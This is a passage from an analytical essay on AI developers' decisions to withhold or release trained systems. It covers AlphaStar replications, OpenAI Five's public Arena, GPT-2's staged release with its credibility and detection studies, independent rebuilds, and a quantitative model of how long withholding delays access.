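They also had to work out details that DeepMind had barely discussed. When they trained the imitation program on the unaltered recorded games, it beat a strong built-in opponent 68% of the time. Showing it rare actions more often and common ones less often raised that to 85%. Because DeepMind had published pseudocode, they didn't have to invent the league, but they still needed a lot of trial and error.

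The finished TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four players ranked Master or Grandmaster, the top two leagues, but 24 of those wins came against two players who usually played Protoss or Terran and had to play Zerg. The two Grandmasters, who did usually play Zerg, won one of their twelve games. Unlike the final AlphaStar, TStarBot-X did not have to look at the map through a limited camera view. Its developers could not obtain an official rating because that required Blizzard's permission.

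Tencent's team released everything, including the trained weights, and hoped players would use the program as a sparring partner. It could run on a laptop with a modest graphics card. About a year after AlphaStar's paper, the public had a program that could beat Grandmasters, though it played only one of the game's three races and had trained on a single map.

The Chinese AI company SenseTime went further with DI-star. SenseTime (2022) announced that the program had played 100 million practice games in five weeks and was on a par with top professionals. The company gave no scores, and it was also promoting its AI services to game companies. Zhou Hang, an eight-time Chinese StarCraft II champion, vouched for the program's strength in the announcement, but he worked for SenseTime. According to the project's own description, reproduced in the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, the downloadable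 models play at Master or Grandmaster level. SenseTime also released the training code, with a guide to training on a single PC, under a license that allows commercial use. A smaller project, *mini AlphaStar*, released its final model too, and warned that training one on a laptop was hard.

DeepMind returned to StarCraft II with research on learning from recorded games alone. Mathieu (2021) presented an early version, *StarCraft II Unplugged*, at a workshop. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) released the network design, the tools for preparing recorded games and the code for the imitation stage. They explained that training without practice games takes much less computing power, which opens the subject to more researchers. DeepMind states in the documentation that the code includes nothing for training through practice games, the stage that took AlphaStar from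 the top 16% of players to the top 0.2%.

The best program in the 2023 paper had a rating of 1,578 and the final AlphaStar had 2,968, on a scale that puts a built-in opponent at 1,000. AlphaStar won almost every game against the new programs. DeepMind still had the 2019 weights, since Mathieu and colleagues could run them. By then Tencent and SenseTime had both released their own code for league training, the stage DeepMind left out, so keeping its version private no longer stopped outsiders from studying leagues. Outsiders still had no program of AlphaStar's quality that could play all three races.

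There seem to be no public reports of DI-star playing on the ladder. That is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a careful cheat would keep quiet, but there are practical reasons to expect little use. The public models play only Zerg against Zerg, while a Zerg player on the ladder also meets Terran and Protoss opponents. The developers kept their tests on version 4.10.0 of the game because a patch in March 2022 greatly affected performance. Anyone who wanted to cheat with DI-star would have to retrain it for the current rules, and most players would gain rating points rather than money.

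### OpenAI Five's four days in public

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's main building. Each player controls one *hero*, a character with particular abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five learned by self-play, without human games to imitate. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, and earned rewards for things like collecting resources as well as for winning. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of about 159 million weights. During training, updating the network alone used up to 1,536 graphics processors. OpenAI (2019) reported that the system gained about 45,000 years of playing experience over ten months.

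Hand-written rules controlled some of OpenAI Five's play, such as the order in which heroes bought items. It could use only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and its developers had removed a few items that let one player control several units. Valve kept changing the game, so the team developed *surgery*, a way to fit the existing weights into a changed network or a new version of the game and continue training instead of starting over. The team did this more than twenty times, and switched to a new version of the game eight days before the program's biggest match.

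On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. Two days later OpenAI announced that it was retiring the program "as a competitor" but would first let the public play against it from April 18 to 21, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether people could exploit the program or reliably beat it.

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly started. Excluding these games leaves 4,075 wins and 42 losses, a win rate of 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human win came after 459 games, and one team won ten games.

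Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that players had cataloged every weakness and that nobody had found the kind of easy trick that defeats ordinary game bots. The results support this, but they don't show that the program was hard to exploit in general. The team that won ten games accounted for nearly a quarter of all the losses. It may have been very good, or it may have found a winning approach that others would have copied in a second week. An attack like the one on KataGo would have taken far more games than anyone could play in four days.

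OpenAI Five's test was still much tougher than AlphaStar's. DeepMind had AlphaStar play anonymously in at most a few hundred games, which gave a good estimate of its strength against opponents who were playing normally. OpenAI told players they were facing its program and invited them to find its faults. Both companies kept control of their programs and could end the tests whenever they liked, so players could learn only what they could find out on the company's servers while the test ran.

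GamesBeat counted 42,729 games in all, of which about five in six must have been cooperative, with people playing alongside OpenAI Five's heroes. OpenAI reported that testers had felt supported by these teammates and had learned from them. It had not trained the program to play with people and was surprised at how well this worked. When the Arena closed, players could no longer train with OpenAI Five or play against it.

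OpenAI's announcement did not explain why the public could not keep playing. In *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, the speech that opened the match against OG, Brockman had called the match the program's last public event but said he expected other Dota projects to follow. Running costs may have been one reason, since OpenAI asked people to register so it could provide enough servers. Keeping the program up to date with Valve's patches would also have required more training, but training ended on April 22, the day after the Arena closed.

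Seven years later, during the legal fight between Elon Musk and Sam Altman over OpenAI, Brockman gave a reason for keeping the technology private. The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026) reports him saying that one factor in the decision not to open-source it was DeepMind, which had a similar project under way on another game and at that point "had nothing". No other developer in these cases has cited a rival so directly. But Brockman was recalling an old decision during a dispute over OpenAI's conduct, and he described competition as only one factor. That reason had also weakened by April 2019, because DeepMind had shown AlphaStar beating professionals that January. OpenAI still had Rapid to protect, a general training system it had built for the project and had already used to teach a robotic hand to turn a block.

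OpenAI had held back its text generator GPT-2 two months before the Arena because it feared misuse, but it did not make that argument about OpenAI Five. Bots did become a serious problem in Dota 2. Players' *Analyst discovers thousands of bots in ranked Dota 2 matches* reports an estimate that 21.3% of all games in the worst month included bots, and that about eight networks were running the bots. The operators did not have OpenAI's weights. These would probably have been of limited use to them anyway, since the weights covered only 17 heroes and would have needed more training whenever Valve changed the game substantially.

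## GPT-2: a text generator released in four stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of believable English. OpenAI kept the full version private at first and released successively larger versions over nine months while it studied the dangers. The argument over GPT-2 was the first wide public debate about whether a developer should withhold a language model.

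### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 is a *language model*, a neural network that predicts the next word of a text by giving every possible next word a probability. To generate text, a program picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. Researchers usually report the exponential of that average, called *perplexity*. A perplexity of 8 means the network's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely words.

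According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the training text came from 8 million web pages, found by following Reddit links that users had rated well. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with people involved in the episode, reprints one of OpenAI's samples. OpenAI supplied two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story, giving the unicorns four horns, introducing an evolutionary biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz, and describing the valley where he found the animals.

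OpenAI picked its samples of GPT-2's writing by hand. It estimated that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects that are common online, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. The model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI also *fine-tuned* the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. After this training on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write a review to match a chosen star rating.

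### Why OpenAI held it back

OpenAI listed four kinds of misuse that worried it: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam or phishing messages. It published a paper, a small version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could build an equivalent model. It hoped that withholding the full model would initially limit how many did so and give AI researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

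In Shevlane's interviews, a senior OpenAI employee, whom the thesis calls Cameron, said that colleagues grew more worried during 2018 as the samples improved, and urged OpenAI not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. But Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing". OpenAI's staff expected much more dangerous systems within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to withholding models before it mattered. Then, in January 2019, Google researchers wrote that a related method might one day generate long, realistic articles. Cameron and others concluded that Google would release such work in the normal way, so OpenAI should speak first and frame the discussion.

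None of this contradicts OpenAI's stated fear of misuse, but it makes GPT-2 an unusual case because OpenAI wanted other developers to copy its decision. Brown and Sandholm withheld their poker code without asking anyone else to do the same.

### How the danger differed from cheating at a game

A released copy of Pluribus would mostly have helped people win at poker. GPT-2 had many uses, and the ability that let it write fake articles also made it useful to honest writers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, lists early uses including code completion, grammar correction, poetry, chatbots and games. The ReBeL team could publish its method on Liar's Dice and keep the poker version private, but OpenAI had no harmless substitute for GPT-2, so it released smaller models, which were worse at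 useful and harmful tasks alike.

The victims would also have been different. Online poker players choose to join a game and can leave if they think it is full of bots, whereas people who receive a phishing message or read an invented news story have not chosen to take part.

A poker site can also watch every hand, close an account and seize the money in it, whereas no single operator oversees all the places where people read text. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the large social platforms look for fake accounts, mainly by checking network addresses, the timing of posts and connections between accounts. Those methods work whether a person or a program wrote the posts. But each platform protects only its own users, and a propagandist can also send email or set up a website.

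OpenAI found it harder than the poker researchers did to estimate the damage a release would do. Pluribus's winning margin converts directly into dollars per hour. Nobody had a comparable figure for fake news, so OpenAI and its partners measured what they could, such as whether readers found the text credible.

### The four releases

| Release in 2019 | Weights | Share of the full model | Also published |
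|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector, updated report |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later revised the figures.)

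OpenAI's report describes staged release as the approach from the start, but in February OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" appeared in May. MIT Technology Review reported this as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which seems fair.

In May OpenAI also began sharing the larger models privately. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied how readers respond to generated news, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. Partners could use the model only for the agreed research and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

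These terms gave OpenAI some outside scrutiny and limited the chance of a leak, but OpenAI still chose who did the scrutinizing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access, partly so that researchers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran the main experiments. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. In the first experiment, a person chose the most readable three or four out of every 20 attempts. The appendix to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020) records that the first round, in July 2019, had 125 readers for each version. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-weight model's articles credible, compared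 with around 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the figure for the real article. With 125 readers, a result of 75% has a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, so this test could have missed a sizeable gap between the larger models and the real article.

In the second experiment, no person selected the stories, because a spammer would want to produce articles in bulk. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on scales of 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10.

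| Model | Average credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million weights | 6.07 |
| 774 million weights | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 6.91 |

The gap between the smallest and largest of these models is roughly a quarter of a point per question. Readers often excused mistakes. One reader noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody in the study suggested that a machine had written what they read. All the stories were based on one article, so the experiment can't show how GPT-2 would do on other subjects.

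When OpenAI released the third model in August, it wrote that the first results of this research made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, it wrote that the new scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because the improvement over the third model was small. These statements are compatible because the August one concerned how convincing the text was, while the November one concerned the added risk of releasing the full model. That risk had fallen because OpenAI had already released a model nearly as good.

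Staged release has a weakness as a test of safety. If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, every step can look small even when the total difference is large. The difference of 0.19 between the last two models was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more readers. They had found the previous step, of 0.65, to be significant. OpenAI had taken that step in August, two months before the second study was finished.

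### Whether software could detect it

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on how the text was generated. In *top-k sampling*, the program picks each word from only the *k* most likely candidates, often 40. In *nucleus sampling*, it picks from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%. Both methods avoid strange words that can make a passage incoherent, but they leave a statistical trace.

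OpenAI's first detector classified texts by how often words and pairs of words appeared. When GPT-2 picked from all possible words, the detector was right on 88% of texts for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. When GPT-2 picked only from the 40 most likely words, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. OpenAI's later detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% on text from the full model.

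But a detector could fail completely on text from a sampling method it was not trained on. One trained on top-40 text identified other top-40 text 99% of the time but did no better than chance on freely sampled text. Training on nucleus samples mostly solved this problem. When Solaiman and colleagues tested a detector on text from a copy of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, the detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

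Even 95% accuracy is too low for a website to remove generated posts automatically. Suppose a site receives a million posts, GPT-2 wrote 1% of them, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 generated posts but also 49,500 posts by people, so people will have written more than four in five of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, that share falls to about one in eleven. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%.

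The Middlebury researchers found a more promising use for an imperfect detector in spotting large campaigns of generated text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writings and generated about 50 texts from each version. The texts mostly matched the intended ideology and vocabulary, although the white supremacist version's output briefly attacked Christianity. The best available detector caught only a small share of the texts, but it almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even one or two in a hundred posts from the same network, an investigator therefore has good reason to look closer. The method is useless for judging a single message.

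### The search for misuse

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. It sorted possible offenders into three groups: people with few skills, people able to build a tool such as a spam program, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments.

OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those people showed little technical understanding. Up to November, OpenAI had found no sign of anyone writing code for spam or phishing with GPT-2 and no large-scale misuse.

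This is decent evidence about the first two groups, who tend to discuss their plans in public, but it reveals very little about governments. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models, but not what those governments had done with them. The monitoring also could not test OpenAI's decision in November, because the public had not had the full model to misuse.

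### Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours in the spring of 2019 trying to rebuild the full model. He had never worked with this type of network. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) reports that he spent €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him the rest of the computing for free through a program for researchers, and he later estimated its value at about $43,000.

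On June 6, Leahy announced that he would publish the model on July 1 unless somebody convinced him not to. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of GPT-2's developers had an hour-long call with him. Clark described how propagandists might use such a model, and afterward Leahy was better informed but still inclined to publish.

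Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, persuaded Leahy with a different argument. Shlegeris thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm but would set a bad example, because developers of more dangerous systems should be able to delay a release without others mocking or undercutting them. Leahy announced on June 13 that he would keep the model private.

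Leahy's copy turned out to be much weaker than he had thought, worse even than the smallest model OpenAI had released. Rowan Zellers, who was building a similar system at the University of Washington, thought Leahy had got almost everything right but had used too little training data. Leahy had to guess at the data and training settings because OpenAI had not published them. Withholding them therefore slowed down one capable outsider, though probably by months at most.

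Commenters on *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong of Leahy's decision, disagreed about what it proved. One argued that Leahy lost nothing by giving up a model that didn't work, and that doing so made him part of the story. Another replied that he had read and answered a great many objections before he changed his mind. Both can be right, but the episode shows only that a person can be persuaded to follow a norm, not that Leahy would have followed it with something valuable to publish.

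### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University with no prior experience with language models, published an equivalent of the full GPT-2 on August 22, 2019, two days after OpenAI released its third model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, as OpenAI had described, and removed duplicates and very short pages. They also published the data.

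Their model's perplexity was close to the original's on most tests. Shevlane compares the published figures and places their model slightly behind the full GPT-2 and ahead of the third model. Theirs was the first model of about that quality that anyone could download.

Gokaslan and Cohen put a single training run at about $50,000 at cloud prices. They trained ten versions, using around $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, and the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that somebody willing to wait more than a month could train one version for under $10,000. These sums were within reach of a small company or a well-funded criminal group.

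Google had a commercial reason to help. It rents out its own AI chips, and researchers who learned to train large models on those chips would probably keep using them. Gokaslan said the Google team asked the students to release their model quietly, because it did not want headlines about handing out dangerous computing power.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2, most of which had not released the result. Hugging Face, which normally published its models, promised in May not to release a bigger one until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that this seemed fair, given how much the company had borrowed from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to release its bigger model soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 Labs held back its larger model although it thought the fears were exaggerated. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2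 and published the code but not the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity.

So some developers followed OpenAI's example without sharing its view of the danger. Shevlane also counts Pluribus, which appeared that July, among the systems that large companies withheld because of risk. GPT-2 alone can't explain that decision, since Brown and Sandholm had given the same reason for withholding Libratus two years earlier.

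Salesforce departed from this pattern in September by publishing CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that let users choose the style of the text. The company argued that one developer's restraint was not an adequate defense against misuse.

### Grover and the case for releasing the generator

Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced Grover in late May 2019. They built it to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. It took a headline and the address of a news site as input, which made it easier to control than GPT-2. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

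Grover's makers then turned the same network into a detector, which identified text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. Their project page, *Grover* (2019), argues that the best detector is a generator, because it has already learned the quirks of text like its own. Zellers concluded that withholding was the greater danger, because researchers who could not study strong generators would have no defense when an adversary built one.

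OpenAI answered that a public release also helps attackers and that detectors can fail. It also found in its own experiments that RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, detected GPT-2's writing better after fine-tuning than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. If that holds generally, people building detectors need a large supply of generated text more than they need the generator. OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling method in May.

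Samples are not enough to prepare for an attacker who fine-tunes a model on new material, though. Researchers need the weights for that, which is a good argument for giving the weights to them, but not to everyone. Zellers's group at first published the smaller generators, the training code and detectors of every size, and sent the largest generator to researchers who asked for it by email. Zellers vetted them only by searching for their names online. In September the group released the largest generator to everyone. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) explained that they saw little harm in this because similar models were public by then.

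Grover's release may have helped opponents of withholding models more than its makers intended. They had held back their own strongest model for a time, but the material they released gave two students, Gokaslan and Cohen, most of what they needed to reproduce GPT-2. The students adapted Grover's training code to build their version, OpenGPT-2.

In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that reviewers might study the code of a smaller model and vote on whether to publish the full one. That would take the decision away from the developer, who has an interest in the outcome. But reviewers who work on the same subject do too, because they want the model.

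### The criticisms

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of language researchers the day after the announcement as largely negative. Many thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract attention. One researcher joked that GPT-2 was now dangerous because its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record (17.48 against 18.3). GPT-2 was indeed a larger version of a known design. But a small improvement in average prediction can accompany a visible change in the generated text, and the length and coherence of GPT-2's samples were new.

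The charge of publicity-seeking is harder to settle. A developer that calls its model too risky to release is also claiming to have built something impressive, and outsiders can't easily separate the warning from the boast. Some researchers complained that journalists had tried GPT-2 before scientists could. Cameron partly concedes the point, saying that OpenAI wanted attention for a debate about publishing. Cameron is an insider with a reason to present the decision favorably, but OpenAI's later conduct supports this account to some extent. It published its findings, including those that made its fears look exaggerated, and eventually released the model.

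The critics had a stronger argument about the evidence. In February OpenAI had samples and plausible scenarios but no study showing that GPT-2 would help a propagandist or a spammer. Some researchers argued that its output was too unreliable for either. One of Cameron's colleagues warned in April that the policy team was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions. OpenAI replied that withholding the model would allow time for that research. This is reasonable when the delay is short, because a developer can still release a model later but can't undo a release.

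Withholding GPT-2 hindered open research, and OpenAI made this worse by giving access to so few people. Zellers recalled that the partnership program offered his group only a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld models, without the weights or any control over the sampling method. That was useless for studying detection, so the group built Grover. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it. Shevlane argues that wider access for researchers would have removed one of the main reasons for replicating the model, and the origins of Grover and OpenGPT-2 support this.

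When OpenAI released the full model in November, larger models were already public. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. Cameron acknowledged that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

Looking back on the episode in 2024, Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, compared predictions about AI to bets on financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He saw a serious problem in using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still supported another proposal from the original announcement, that governments should systematically monitor how AI spreads and affects society.

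## When withholding delays access, and by how much

OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 private for almost nine months, but two students at Brown University published a model of similar quality after about six. Withholding a capability delays access only until somebody else supplies an equivalent, and the time this takes varies widely. Chess players had Stockfish before AlphaZero existed. More than seven years after Pluribus was announced, nobody seems to have published a program that demonstrably matches it.

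### What a delay is worth

Let *d* be the delay, the number of months until any other developer supplies an equivalent. Let *h* be the marginal harm avoided in each of those months, *b* the benefit lost in each, and *D* the value of any defenses that people build in the meantime. The net value of withholding is then

*V* = *d* × (*h* − *b*) + *D*.

Only added harm counts toward *h*. BF Corp's $10 million a year does not count, because the group had its own program and would have earned the money whatever Brown and Sandholm decided.

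Some invented figures show how the formula works for Pluribus. Suppose public code would have put 500 more bots at tables with a $1 big blind, each playing 100 hours a month and winning the $10 an hour estimated earlier. Other players would have lost an extra $500,000 a month. If free code would also have saved researchers and hobbyists $50,000 worth of work a month, each month of delay would have been worth $450,000. With only 50 extra bots, the harm and the benefit would have canceled out. Nobody knows how many bots a release would have added, so nobody can say with confidence that withholding the code was worth it.

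Developers often defend a release by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. In the formula, that makes *d* small, so the decision matters less. But it does not change whether *h* is larger than *b*, so it can't make a harmful release beneficial. The argument works only if withholding has a one-off disadvantage that outweighs the benefit of a short delay.

### Why the least cautious developer sets the delay

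Suppose that five developers can each build a system, and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing it in any given year. The chance that all five hold back for a year is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If five developers have the system and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing it each year, the average wait for the first release is about 2.4 years, compared with ten years if only one developer had it. If four of the five would never release it and the fifth has a 50% chance each year, the average wait is two years.

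Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can release too much even if every member wants only what is best for everyone. In their model, each developer's estimate of a release's value is the true value plus a random error, and a developer releases if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic estimate determines whether the release happens. If the release is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero, each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four developers and 58% with five.

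Developers can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence. Suppose the true values of possible releases average zero and vary as much as the errors in developers' estimates. A lone developer should then release whenever its estimate is above zero. If there are two developers, each should release only when its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and if there are four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. Developers can also pool what they know, or agree to follow a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety.

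If a release would do good, having many developers makes it more likely to happen. In the same model, if the release is beneficial by one standard deviation, the chance that all five developers wrongly hold back is about 1 in 10,000. Go looks more like this case, since DeepMind kept its programs private but other developers released theirs, and professionals improved once they had programs of their own. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their principle might have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War.

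In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often limit the damage. A promising drug, for example, must pass many safety tests after its discoverer decides to pursue it. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Poker sites are institutions that limit the damage, though imperfectly, and generated text has no equivalent.

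The 41% figure assumes that the developers decide independently. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that real decision-makers usually share some of their information. The developers who rebuilt GPT-2 also influenced one another. This influence favored caution when others persuaded Connor Leahy to withhold his copy, and release when the Brown students built on Grover's code.

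Influence of this kind makes developers more likely to act alike. Suppose the five are equally likely to adopt a common norm, which cuts each one's yearly chance of releasing to 2%, or to dismiss the danger, which raises it to 18%. Each still has a 10% chance on average, but the chance that at least one releases within a year is 10% if the norm takes hold and 63% if it does not. That averages about 36%, compared with 41% if they decided independently. A developer who wants a long delay therefore has more to gain from persuading the others, as OpenAI roughly tried to do with GPT-2, than from being careful alone.

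### How long the rebuilds took

The delays in the table start from the date the developer described the system. The main obstacle was skilled work for the poker programs, which were cheap to train, and computing power for the Go, StarCraft and text systems.

| System | Main obstacle | Nearest public equivalent | Delay | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus (July 2019) | Skilled work | None shown to match it | More than 7 years | $144 for the original |
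| Libratus (December 2017) | Skilled work | DecisionHoldem (January 2022), not tested against professionals | About 4 years | About 4,000 core hours |
| AlphaZero at chess (December 2017) | None | Stockfish, already public | None | None needed |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Computing | ELF OpenGo (May 2018) | Under 7 months | 2,000 graphics processors for 16 days |
| Full GPT-2 (February 2019) | Computing | OpenGPT-2 (August 2019) | 6 months | About $50,000 per training run |
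| AlphaStar (October 2019) | Computing | TStarBot-X (2020), one race only | More than 7 years for all three races | 144 graphics processors for 57 days, for one race |

Pluribus was the cheapest of these systems to train, yet it has gone as long as any of the others without a public match. At least two programmers tried to rebuild it. Ecosyste.ms lists one attempt that began in February 2020 and stopped that October, and fedden, a GitHub user, described another as a "best effort" at the paper's key ideas. Neither project included match results showing how well its program played.

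Researchers made more progress in two-player poker. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) offered four strong programs and a website for testing others against them. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2022) released DecisionHoldem, which they called the first open-source high-level program for two-player no-limit hold'em. Computing its blueprint took three or four days on a 48-core workstation, which would cost about $50 at the rate used for Pluribus.

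DecisionHoldem's main result is too large to be a reliable measure of its strength. Zhou and colleagues report that it beat Slumbot by more than 730 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about sixteen times ReBeL's margin over the same program. A player who folded every hand would lose an average of 750, because the two players take turns posting half a big blind and a whole one. DecisionHoldem was probably exploiting a weakness in Slumbot's play. The result does not show that it could have beaten the professionals who lost to Libratus, so the delay may have been longer than four years.

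Poker took so long partly because programs were hard to test. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), from a company that sells poker training software, points out that the Annual Computer Poker Competition ended in 2018 and that professionals are expensive to hire. Since 2021 researchers have been able to test their programs against Slumbot online, but Slumbot plays only the two-player game. Somebody who had rebuilt Pluribus would have struggled to prove it. They might also have preferred to keep it secret, since a good poker program earns more if nobody knows about it.

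Go attracted companies that wanted publicity and volunteers who wanted the program. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) attributes the failure to rebuild the first AlphaGo to the difficulty of obtaining the hundreds of thousands of expert games it needed. Computing power was probably another obstacle, because AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors just to play Lee Sedol, according to Facebook (2019). AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, and Tencent also released PhoenixGo, a program based on that design, with a trained network. DeepMind did more to end the delay by publishing a simpler method than it did to prolong it by keeping the weights.

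These dates show when the public got an equivalent, but cheats may have had one earlier. Withholding prevents harm only until cheats have an equivalent, while everyone else goes without the benefits until a public one exists. With the invented figures used earlier for Pluribus, if cheats had rebuilt it privately after one year and honest users had waited seven, withholding would have prevented $6 million of harm and cost $4.2 million in lost benefits. With 300 extra bots instead of 500, it would have prevented only $3.6 million of harm, less than the benefits lost.

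Computing costs also fall. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000. In January 2026 he beat its score on a collection of tests with about three hours of training that cost $73. That is a fall of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a system that costs *C* to train comes within a budget *B* after

ln(*C* / *B*) / ln 2.5

years. GPT-2 would have come within reach of somebody with $1,000 after about four years. AlphaStar's accelerators, at $400,000, would have taken six and a half. StarCraft training has probably not become cheaper as quickly, because far fewer people work on it. The formula gives Pluribus no protection at all, since its training was cheap from the start. What protected it was the skilled programming, and that has probably become cheaper too, now that language models help write such code, as one did in Eric Jang's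 recent rebuild of AlphaGo.

### What a release would have added

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step checklist for assessing the marginal risk, or added harm, of releasing AI models with public weights. An analyst should identify the threat, the harm that already happens without the release, the existing defenses, the evidence of added harm, the ease of building new defenses, and the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues applied the checklist to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

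The announcements of Pluribus and GPT-2 would also have fallen short. Brown and Sandholm did not name the threat in their sentence in *Science*, and in interviews Brown did not compare Pluribus with the bots and solvers already on sale. OpenAI named four threats in February 2019 but had no evidence of added harm until its partners ran their experiments. A cheat using AlphaStar would have gained mostly rating points, and Blizzard's rule changes would have weakened the program over time even if nobody detected it.

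Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted service is safe, because its safeguards can fail too. They also say that their checklist isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding it, which the delay formula represents as *b*.

### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

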